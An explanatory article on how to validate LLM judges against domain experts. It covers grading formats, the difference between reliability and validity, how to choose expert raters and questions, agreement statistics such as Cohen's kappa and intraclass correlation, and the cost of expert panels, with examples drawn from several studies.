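# Validating automatic judges of AI answers against domain experts

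## What an automatic judge does and what it means to validate one

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. An LLM judge, also called an automatic judge or autorater, is an LLM that evaluates an answer, usually one written by another model, and returns a grade, a preference or a list of faults. Developers use judges to compare models, select training data and screen answers before users see them. Many of these answers are now in specialised scientific fields, where a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Validating a judge means testing its verdicts against those of domain experts, people with research or professional training in the answer's field, and using the results to decide what work the judge can take over from them.

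### What goes in and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper critical of using automatic judges, describes them with a simple scheme borrowed from an earlier survey. A judge takes a text, a criterion, a format for the verdict and sometimes a reference answer, meaning a solution known to be good. In practice the prompt also includes the question, and it may include a rubric (a written list of criteria) or the sources that the answer cites. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The explanations deserve some suspicion because, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers have checked whether they are coherent or consistent, but never whether they reflect how the model reached its verdict.

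In an invented example, the question is why some leaves turn red in autumn. Answer A reads: "The green chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers red pigments that were in the leaf all summer." Answer B reads: "The chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow carotenoids. The red comes from anthocyanins, most of which the leaf makes in autumn." Answer B is right. Answer A is what many people half remember, but it is wrong about where the red comes from, which is what the question asked.

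A judge can grade these answers in three formats:

- **Score.** The judge sees one answer and a scale, say accuracy from 1 to 5. It might give A a 4 and B a 5. A plant physiologist might give A a 2.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees both answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie. It picks B, and so does the physiologist.
- **Checklist.** The judge sees one answer and a rubric written for this question. Does the answer mention the breakdown of chlorophyll? Does it name anthocyanins as the source of the red? Does it state that the leaf makes them in autumn? A passes one item of three and B passes all of them.

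The same judge, with the same gap in its knowledge of pigments, looks lenient when it scores an answer and faultless when it compares answers. It does well with the checklist because someone who knew about anthocyanins wrote the rubric, which supplies part of the expertise the judge would otherwise need.

Each format has practical drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, note that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. A checklist with one item is a pass-or-fail test, the usual format for a safety filter, and it can fail by letting harmful text through or by raising false alarms. A judge that is reliable in one format may not be reliable in another. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm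 audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight judges and found no set-up that was reliable in all three formats, although they used different texts for each format, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why researchers turned to judges

A team that changes its model every week and wants a thousand answers checked each time will not find enough experts, such as dietitians or botanists, at a price it is likely to pay. For about two decades, the cheaper alternative was to score an answer by how closely its words matched a reference answer. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE measures how many of the reference's word sequences occur in the answer. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can match.

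*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) tested these metrics on 100 answers from a French-language system that reads plant descriptions and answers questions about single traits. One biodiversity expert rated every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and terminology. BLEU correlated with the accuracy ratings at about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The highest correlation was 0.42, between BERTScore and relevance, and no metric got above about 0.11 for terminology.

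In one of their examples, the system was asked about the colour of the hairs under the leaflets and described "semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs". The reference answer was "The hairs are white." The expert gave the system 5 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, but its BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100 because it had added correct detail in words that the reference didn't use.

The study is small, and its expert rated nearly every answer highly (the mean accuracy rating was 4.74). The small variation in ratings by itself lowers correlations. The study is decent evidence against judging answers by counting words, but it did not test the LLM judges that have replaced that method, so it doesn't support using them.

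### From general chat to specialist questions

The evidence for automatic judges came from general chat. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, on subjects from travel writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, also judged the pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. On a sample of votes from a public website where anybody could compare two chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time.

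The claim that judges match people "over 80%" of the time comes from these results. With ties included, the 85% and 81% drop to 66% and 63%. Ties here include cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared. It was around 70% when the two were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better, so a test full of lopsided pairs raises the judge's agreement rate. The paper calls its raters experts because graduate students are more skilled than the average crowd worker, but each rater marked a random selection of questions, not ones matched to their field, so for specialist purposes they were ordinary raters.

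*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians, who had about ten years of experience on average, and ten clinical psychologists, who had about fifteen. For each field, the researchers wrote 25 requests on topics such as disease management, food allergies, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every request. The researchers used only two models because more would have taken too much of the experts' time. The experts chose the better answer overall, answered two narrower questions about each pair, and gave reasons. GPT-4 did the same, once with a plain prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist.

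With an expert persona, the judge agreed with experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, which are the figures people usually quote from this study. Without the persona, it agreed with them 64% and 60% of the time. Experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time, so agreement was seven to twelve points lower across the two versions of the judge.

| Question put to judge and experts | Dietetics, plain judge | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, plain judge | Mental health, expert persona |
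|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

The large changes in the rows for single aspects rest on too few questions to be reliable. Two such questions for each of 25 requests, spread over five aspects, give about ten per aspect, so the drop in clarity from 70% to 40% may come from three questions. The overall effect of the persona is just as unreliable, because one request in 25 equals four percentage points, and the gain may be a single changed verdict in each field.

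The experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The psychologists often preferred the shorter answer, because too much information can worry or confuse a client. GPT-4 also overlooked advice that the experts thought dangerous. One answer told a person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms, and a psychologist wrote, "Response A is bad. Like harmful, bad."

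Szymanski and colleagues then recruited ten lay people per field to compare the same answers. The judge without a persona agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and adding the expert persona lowered agreement to 76%. The researchers explain that developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences, so a judge's verdicts reflect those preferences. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

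All three models are now old, so 64% is not a good estimate of how a judge from late 2026 would perform. Newer work suggests that lay people still differ from experts, but that automatic judges can agree with experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people in distress. Two recent judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, used a nine-item rubric that the team had developed with a clinical psychologist, and they agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Lay raters, by majority vote, identified only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained raters thought endorsed the user's own version of events. It is unclear whether the judges did well because the models were better or because they had the rubric. Szymanski's judge had neither advantage, and it also had a vaguer task, choosing the answer it preferred rather than identifying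 a defined behaviour.

### Reliability and validity

A judge's agreement with experts is different from its agreement with itself, but people confuse the two, partly because self-agreement is much easier to measure, since it requires no experts. Chehbouni and colleagues take their definitions from measurement theory in the social sciences. Reliability is freedom from random error, so that the same procedure gives the same score when repeated. Validity is freedom from systematic error, so that the score reflects the concept it is supposed to measure, which here is whatever experts in the field mean by a good answer. If the judge in the leaf example gives Answer A a 4 on every run, it is perfectly reliable, but if the physiologist's 2 is right, the judge is also wrong every time, and more runs will not reveal the error.

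Some judges are not even reliable. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each under identical settings. On the chat comparisons from Zheng's benchmark, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, returned the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Switching off the random sampling by which a model picks its words makes it repeat its verdicts, but did not make them more correct. On a test of whether summaries fit their source documents, Qwen3-32B scored 79.2% without sampling, an average of 79.4% in single runs with sampling, and 80.6% with the majority verdict of three runs.

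A judge can easily be consistent with itself and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models each score 300 answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave exactly the same score on all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and were about 23 and 10 points too high. Both judges were weak, and the answers came from a very weak model, so these figures should not be generalized, but stronger judges can show the same pattern.

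A judge may also give steady verdicts because it fails to detect what it is meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this by editing scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the order, register or layout of the words. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by deleting a "may", and three human annotators decided whether an edit really had that effect. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that it ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, so all seven judges would have passed a robustness check that only rephrases answers. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, and on only 21% of those that deleted a hedge. Most of the seven were their makers' cheaper models, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, still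 missed more than two in five of the edits that mattered.

Comparing a judge with people solves this problem, provided the people measured the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues are sceptical of these comparisons too. They trace how later papers reused a well-known set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 under a fixed definition, but some of the later papers gave their judges a different definition, or none, and scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When judges and annotators answer different questions, the correlation between their ratings is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

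### The question a validation answers

A study can establish whether a judge may replace experts for a particular task, dimension and decision, but not whether the judge is good in general. GPT-4's record as a judge differed between chat and dietetics. It may also have differed between dimensions, though the figures for single aspects are thin. The decision matters because an error that is harmless for one decision can undermine another. The judge that gave the leaf answers a 4 and a 5 is good enough to choose between the two systems that wrote them, but not to decide whether Answer A can go into a school textbook.

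*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses LLM judges for three kinds of verdict in its benchmark. To validate them, five domain experts relabelled a sample of each judge's decisions without knowing the judge's label or which model had produced the answer. For all three kinds of verdict, judge and expert agreed about as often as pairs of experts did. The authors took this as grounds for scoring the benchmark automatically, though it supports using the judges only for those three kinds of verdict.

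They compared the judge's agreement with the experts' own because a percentage alone is hard to interpret. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge that compared AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, the same rate as Szymanski's judge with dietitians. But the experts who read the research reports agreed with each other only 58% of the time, against 75% for the dietitians. So 68% puts Szymanski's judge below a typical colleague and the research-report judge above one, though the second result comes from only ten pairs of reports.

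## Choosing the experts and the questions to put to them

A judge's agreement with experts depends on who the experts are and what the researchers ask them. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* while keeping the judge the same. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the literature and write long reports with citations. Its computer science questions come from real users. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each report on four dimensions and averages the marks. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers, according to a rubric that language models write for each question. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

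The raters were five freelancers, paid $31 an hour on average. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. Four worked in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, a rater read reports from three systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields three pairs to compare with the judge's scores. Hwang and colleagues matched raters to questions in three ways:

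| | Random | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Random draw from the benchmark | Each rater picked benchmark questions within or near their field | Each rater wrote questions on a topic they knew intimately |
| What raters judged | Overall preference | Each dimension, then overall preference | Each dimension, then overall preference |
| Questions and pairs | 200 and 600 | 20 and 60 | 25 and 75 |
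| Raters per question | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the random setting, the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (55.0%), though both rates were low. Hwang and colleagues also computed Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between two rankings, which was 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems and 0.25 for single reports. Averaging over many reports partly cancels the errors on each one, so a judge can rank systems tolerably and still assess single reports poorly. The 0.40 is also imprecise, because with six systems, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.13.

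### How much expertise is enough

In this study, the judge agreed less often with raters who knew the subject better. On overall preference, it agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts on 57.3%. One might expect the opposite, because more knowledgeable raters make fewer careless or ignorant choices.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't reproduce a specialist's assessment. People who have worked on a topic for years know which papers a report ought to cite, and they expect more support for each claim. The judge's agreement with experts on citation recall fell from 63.3% for near-experts to 53.3% for deep experts. Specialists also apply their own standards. One rater's preferences most closely followed their own marks for relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to citation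 recall. For example, if two answers both attribute the red of autumn leaves to anthocyanins, a specialist in leaf pigments might prefer the one that mentions the dispute over why leaves make them. A judge built around general criteria is unlikely to predict that preference.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages represent 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and samples this small would often differ by eight points through chance. The settings also differed in more than expertise. The deep experts had new questions, the mathematician joined the panel, and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit, to which the researchers had lost access. The last change should have raised agreement, since leaving Elicit out of the random setting raises it from 51.6% to 58.9%. On answer relevance, agreement instead rose from 43.3% with near-experts to 54.7% with deep experts.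 Only one person rated each question, so nobody knows whether two deep experts would have agreed with each other. If they wouldn't, the lower figure reflects specialists' tastes more than the judge's quality.

A follow-up on relevance partly supports that second reading. The researchers showed the raters 151 passages from 20 reports with large disagreements. The raters and the judge had differed on each passage, and the judge's reasoning was included where available. Both near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts tended to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

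Too little expertise is a clearer problem. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged what had become of research questions in astronomy, such as whether later work had answered them. The one rater without expertise had a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.17 with any other rater, human or model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, the difference expertise makes depends on what is being rated. On 60 of the replies that Chi and colleagues studied, two clinically trained raters reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, against 0.53 between lay and trained raters. On whether the reply endorsed the user's own account, the figures were 0.40 and 0.41, so the trained raters agreed with each other no better than with lay people.

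Training in the task can sometimes replace expertise in the field. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares experts, trained coders, crowd workers and language models at classifying texts by a written rule. When the models agreed on a text, experts agreed 93% of the time and trained coders did about as well, but crowd workers did much worse. When the models disagreed, agreement between experts dropped to 60%. More expertise would not have helped much with these texts, because either the text or the rule was ambiguous.

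Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing raters based on whose judgment the automatic judge will replace. Near-experts are the better reference standard when it replaces general readers of research, but if the dimension being rated needs deep knowledge, researchers should recruit specialists and have them write the questions. This advice is sensible whether or not the eight-point gap is real.

### Which questions and which systems

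Specialists who write their own questions know what a full answer requires, but they may ask things that ordinary users never would. Questions from real users reflect a genuine need, but some are vague or badly worded, and raters may then disagree about what the question means as well as about the answer.

As in Zheng and colleagues' chat comparisons, agreement also depends on how far apart the systems are in quality. When Hwang and colleagues restricted the random setting to the two best systems, the judge agreed with the experts on 43.4% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 55.3%. With one strong and one weak system, these figures rose to 83.7% and 73.1%. Overall agreement varied less between judges, ranging from 51.5% to 57.1% across six set-ups that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. A developer who wants to know whether a judge can choose between two versions of a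 good model should therefore test it on answers from systems that close in quality.

### One overall preference or one dimension at a time

Asking which answer is better overall is quick and doesn't require raters to learn definitions, but it is a poor way to test a judge that marks separate dimensions. In the near-expert setting, the judge's marks for answer recall matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of how well each report covered what they expected on 58.3%. For deep experts, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. The experts had evidently preferred reports for reasons other than coverage.

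The judge and the experts must also assess the same material. Hwang and colleagues first let the experts and the judge each choose which claims to check for citation support. Agreement rose in a follow-up that gave both the same claims. The order of the questions may also matter. In both settings with separate dimensions, raters gave their overall preference after rating relevance, coverage and citations. This may have shifted their preferences towards the judge's criteria, so one can't directly compare the 65.0% and 57.3% from those settings with the 51.6% from the random setting, where raters followed their own taste.

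Narrow, well-defined questions can produce much higher agreement. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a model's labels for the steps in 25 records of AI systems at work, and for the links between those steps. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a judge matched the combined labels of five experts exactly on 89% of items for memorisation and 92% for validity. On a five-level score for structure, the judge matched the experts exactly on only 66.7% of items but was within one level of them on 98.5%.

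Splitting a question further doesn't always help. For long answers to clinical questions, *CQA-Eval* (2025) recommends fine-grained instructions for correctness and coarse ones for relevance. An expert can check a sentence for errors more easily than an entire answer, but a sentence's relevance may depend on the rest of the answer.

### Taking the criteria from specialists' practice

Researchers who ask about separate dimensions have to choose them, and a model developer's list is likely to leave out things that specialists notice. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, derived their list from scientists' comments on answers about the scientists' own papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions and criticised a system's answers, and a team that included a model developer sorted the faults. Of the team's 49 initial labels,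 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one case, the system had described how engineers tested a microphone array before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it had left out the main early test, which had produced most of the lessons, and called this an error of chronology.

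The team merged the labels into a schema of 20 error types in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures of synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. They then tried the schema with ten more scientists, each of whom wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. The scientists first commented freely on the answers and then went through a checklist based on the schema.

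Without prompting, all ten scientists noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, such as a wrong author or journal. With the checklist, eight more did, according to the paper's table, though its text lists only five. The checklist always came second, so a second look may have helped, but for any other type of error it added at most four scientists. The scientists were judging answers about their own papers, and most didn't think to check the references. If a validation study collects only free comments or overall preferences, a judge that correctly flags a false citation may therefore appear to disagree with the experts. A checklist can help with this, but several scientists found the long one used here tiring.

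The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old open model, so the frequency of each error is out of date. The error categories should last longer, at least in science and engineering. Even there, some scientists asked for full technical detail where others complained of verbosity.

For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) assembled a panel of twelve specialists in high-temperature superconductivity. This is the ability of some copper compounds to conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high, though still very cold, temperatures. The panel wrote 67 questions and a rubric with four main dimensions: balanced perspective, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and support by evidence. The rubric includes balance because physicists have argued about the mechanism for decades, and where specialists disagree, a good answer has to alert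 the reader to the different views.

For some questions, the panel also listed what an answer should contain. One question asked for the evidence that copper-based superconductors have a quantum critical point (a phase transition at absolute zero). The panel listed ten findings, and the best answers covered only a small part of the list. The systems had missed relevant papers, even ones in their database, because those papers never used the term "quantum critical point". A specialist sees the connection without the term, but a judge without the list could easily miss the same findings as the systems it grades.

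Nine of the specialists graded answers from six systems as good, ok or bad. Guo and colleagues kept a grade only if the same specialist had graded all six systems on that question and dimension, so a harsh grader couldn't put one system at a disadvantage. The specialists could also write comments, which identified faults that had no separate dimension in the rubric, such as citing an early finding that later work had overturned. The study's questions, expected answers and rubric are the kind of material needed to test an automatic judge, though the study did not test one.

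A study by Hwang and colleagues suggests that experts can save time by correcting a draft rubric instead of writing every one from scratch. Five raters ranked three rubrics for questions they had just judged. One was written by people, one by a model from its own knowledge, and one by a model from points it collected in the systems' reports. The collected rubric won 70% of its comparisons, against 40% for the other automatic rubric and 28% for the human one. However, the raters were told to reward coverage, which favours a rubric that pools many reports.

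### Blinding, order and ties

Experts should not know which system wrote an answer, and Guo and colleagues hid the names. Layout and style can still reveal which system wrote an answer, so Hwang and colleagues put all reports into one format. Their judge ranked Elicit second of six, but the experts ranked it fifth, and the researchers suspect that the reformatting had made Elicit's reports less readable.

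Experts should also give their labels before they see the judge's. In the relevance follow-up, raters rarely kept their own labels once they saw the judge's answer and, often, its reasoning. Some of those changes were surely corrections, but when labels are collected this way, researchers can't tell which changes were corrections and which were deference to the judge.

An automatic judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers usually run each pair in both orders. An expert can't read the same two answers afresh, so researchers can instead randomise the order and check afterwards whether the first answer won more often than chance would explain.

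How ties are counted can change the results more than any of this. Hwang and colleagues' 55.0% agreement comes from a strict rule that counts it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. On that reading, the experts contradicted each other much less often than 55.0% suggests, and mostly differed over whether the gap between two answers was large enough to matter.

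The judge's scores are decimals and are almost never equal, so the researchers counted two scores as a tie when they were close enough. They set the cut-off so that the judge tied as often as the experts did. This is reasonable, but they set it on the same data they used to measure agreement, which may make the judge's agreement with the experts look slightly higher than it is. Setting the cut-off on separate pairs would be more cautious.

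### When the judge and the experts rank systems differently

Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) built *CLINB*, a benchmark on climate change. When their automatic judge and a panel of experts disagreed about which model was best, the researchers sided with the judge. Two main groups of specialists took part in the work. The "Scientists" were six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in major national or international climate reports. The 40 "Experts" were mostly doctoral students and postdocs.

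The Scientists chose questions that people had put to a climate chatbot. The Experts, with help from volunteers who run public workshops on climate science, edited drafts by Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce "hybrid" answers. The same people then compared answers in pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned their preferences into a draft rubric for each question, and the Scientists edited the rubrics. The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, used these rubrics to compare answers from seven sources. The Experts compared 1,976 pairs of answers from five of these sources, with three Experts judging each pair. The table gives Elo scores, which are ratings computed from wins and losses, with 95% confidence intervals.

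| System | Judge | Experts | Scientists (72 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 ± 19 | 906 ± 18 | 1040 ± 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 ± 19 | 1115 ± 20 | 1149 ± 111 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 ± 18 | 950 ± 20 | 959 ± 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 ± 18 | 1015 ± 18 | 943 ± 144 |
| Hybrid | 945 ± 18 | 1015 ± 20 | 910 ± 115 |

The judge ranked GPT-5 first of the five systems, by a margin too small to mean much, and the Experts ranked it last. The Scientists then rated 72 of the pairs on which the judge and the Experts had disagreed, and their ranking was close to the judge's. Huebscher and colleagues think that the Experts had grown used to Gemini's style while editing and comparing its drafts, whereas GPT-5 writes more tersely and uses more mathematical notation. Hiding the systems' names would not remove this kind of bias.

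The Scientists' ratings only weakly support this account. They co-authored the paper and had edited the rubrics that the judge followed, so some agreement with the judge was built in, although removing the rubrics from the judge's prompt hardly changed the top of its ranking. The intervals for the Scientists' ratings are also very wide. GPT-5's runs from 925 to 1155 and the hybrid answers' from 795 to 1025, so the 72 pairs don't even establish that the Scientists preferred GPT-5 to the hybrid answers. Familiarity with Gemini also doesn't explain why the Experts' favourite was Claude Opus 4.1.

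The Experts' scores on each dimension suggest a different explanation. They ranked GPT-5 third on knowledge, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and far above the hybrid answers. They ranked it last on presentation and on images, where it scored 633 against 1486 for the hybrid answers because it supplied no images. Images were optional, and the Scientists considered them secondary. Much of the conflict therefore seems to be about how much images and layout should count, which more expertise in climate science would not settle. Familiarity may still have lowered the presentation scores.

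The judge also erred here, giving GPT-5 a respectable 905 for images that didn't exist. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the strength of the rest of the answer raised the score. The Experts separated the systems less sharply on knowledge than the judge did, perhaps because checking every technical detail takes too long. In a fairer test, specialists who had neither edited Gemini's drafts nor helped write the rubrics would rate a random sample of pairs, some with the images removed.

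Credentials don't guarantee effort. The Experts rated hybrid answers edited by the workshop volunteers at 1048 and those edited by other Experts at 1013. The volunteers had searched for and added more evidence. Huebscher and colleagues say that the volunteers were worse at telling good answers from bad, but the volunteers' scores for the different kinds of answer were spread at least as widely as the Experts'.

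### How many raters, and what they cost

Averaging several raters removes some of the noise in their scores. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for creative drawing, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to decide how many it needs. If two single raters' scores correlate at ρ₁, the reliability of the average of k raters is

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

In an earlier set of ratings for the creativity of drawings, ρ₁ was 0.39, so three raters would give a reliability of 0.66, five would give 0.76, and eight would give 0.84. Ratings of scientific answers will have a different ρ₁, which a small pilot can estimate. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters are used to the same model's style, as the CLINB Experts may have been, adding more of them makes the average more stable without making it more correct.

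Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between more raters and more questions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses that ignore differences between raters make results look more certain than they are, and it recommends more ratings per item as an efficient way to reach statistically significant results. In essay marking, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) finds that each type of task requires either four essays with one human rater or two essays with two raters, which is four readings either way.

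A small panel makes it worth checking whether the result depends on one person. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared AI and human consultations. The raters agreed only moderately, but the AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points whichever rater the researchers left out. The same check would suit a five-person panel like that of Hwang and colleagues, whose raters differed widely in what they valued.

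Their figures also allow a rough estimate of cost. Comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or about $25 at $31 an hour. The 200 comparisons in the random setting, each rated twice, come to about 317 hours and $9,800. Rating dimensions separately took 90 minutes per comparison, so the same design would have cost $18,600. The near-expert and deep-expert settings together took only about 68 hours of rating, or $2,100, which helps explain why their results are inconclusive. An 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 65.0% and 57.3% would require roughly 600 pairs in each setting, or more than $9,000 of rating time per setting, even if all the pairs were independent. These estimates exclude recruitment, platform fees and the time experts spend writing questions.

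In the most specialised fields, the shortage of qualified experts may be a greater limit than money. Guo and colleagues write that only a few people in the world could answer their questions at the level required. They collected the systems' answers in December 2024, the panel graded them in early 2025, and the journal article came out in 2026. By then the systems were out of date, as the researchers acknowledge, and grading newer ones the same way would mean asking the panel to start again.

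## Measuring agreement against the experts' own disagreement

Once the experts and the judge have labelled the same answers, researchers need a statistic to measure how well the labels match, and which one they choose can decide whether the judge looks good. In an invented example, a plant physiologist gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5. Judge A gives the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Judge B gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3.

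| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's κ | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Weighted κ (quadratic) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean score difference | +1 | 0 |

Judge A ranks the answers correctly but scores them one point too high. Judge B gets the average score right but ranks some answers in the wrong order.

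### What each statistic measures

Percent agreement is the share of items to which the judge and the expert gave the same label. It suits pairwise comparisons and pass-or-fail checks. On a longer scale, it counts a small disagreement the same as a large one, so both judges in the example score zero. It also depends on how common each label is, because two raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree.

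Cohen's κ corrects for common labels:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Both judges in the example score below zero because their labels never matched the physiologist's, while random labels sometimes would have.

Weighted κ suits ordered scales because it gives partial credit for near misses:

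κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

For each pair of expert grade i and judge grade j, oᵢⱼ is the observed share of items and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The quadratic penalty wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a two-point miss gets four times the penalty of a one-point miss. Weighted kappa can be high even if the judge seldom gives the same grade as the expert.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

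ICC = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error))

The term σ²(raters) measures how much raters differ in leniency. Some versions of the correlation leave it out, which gives Judge A a perfect 1, so a report has to state which version it uses. The correlation also depends on the test set. If the answers are all about equally good, the same errors produce a lower value.

A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, measures whether the judge and the expert put the answers in the same order. It is useful for choosing the best answer or system, and a judge's leniency doesn't affect it. It works badly when most labels are identical. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) cites a set of news summaries in which 89% of the experts' majority scores for consistency were 5 out of 5. A judge that nearly always gives 5 would match most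 of those scores, yet its correlation with them could be close to zero.

The mean score difference is the judge's average score minus the experts'. It is the simplest measure of leniency, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so Judge B has a difference of 0 even though it grades every answer incorrectly.

### Agreement on 102 of 105 answers

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code for predicting risks, such as whether somebody will report a child to a welfare hotline again, and to explain what the code did. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, checked whether each explanation described the code accurately. One author used the same rubric to check 105 of the responses from newer models.

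| | Author: accurate | Author: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: accurate | 102 | 3 |
| Judge: inaccurate | 0 | 0 |

Agreement is 102/105, or 97%. But the judge called every explanation accurate, so chance agreement is also 1 × 0.971 + 0 × 0.029 = 0.971, and κ is 0. The judge flagged none of the 3 real errors, so its sensitivity to errors is 0.

The judge and the author agreed on whether the code estimated the right quantity in 104 of the same 105 responses, and κ was 0.947. Only two more labels matched than the earlier 102, but this time about ten responses were wrong (the number that κ implies), and the raters differed on only one response. For one group of older models, the judge and the author agreed on 86 of 90 explanations. That is a slightly lower percentage than 102 of 105, but κ was 0.840 because more of the explanations were inaccurate and the judge caught most of them.

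The judge may still be able to detect inaccurate explanations in newer models' work despite the κ of 0, because even a judge that catches half of them would miss three in a row one time in eight. On 45 further responses that Zhang and Coston picked for their difficulty, the two raters agreed on 43 and κ was 0.646. Those figures mean that both raters called two explanations inaccurate and that only one rater called two others inaccurate.

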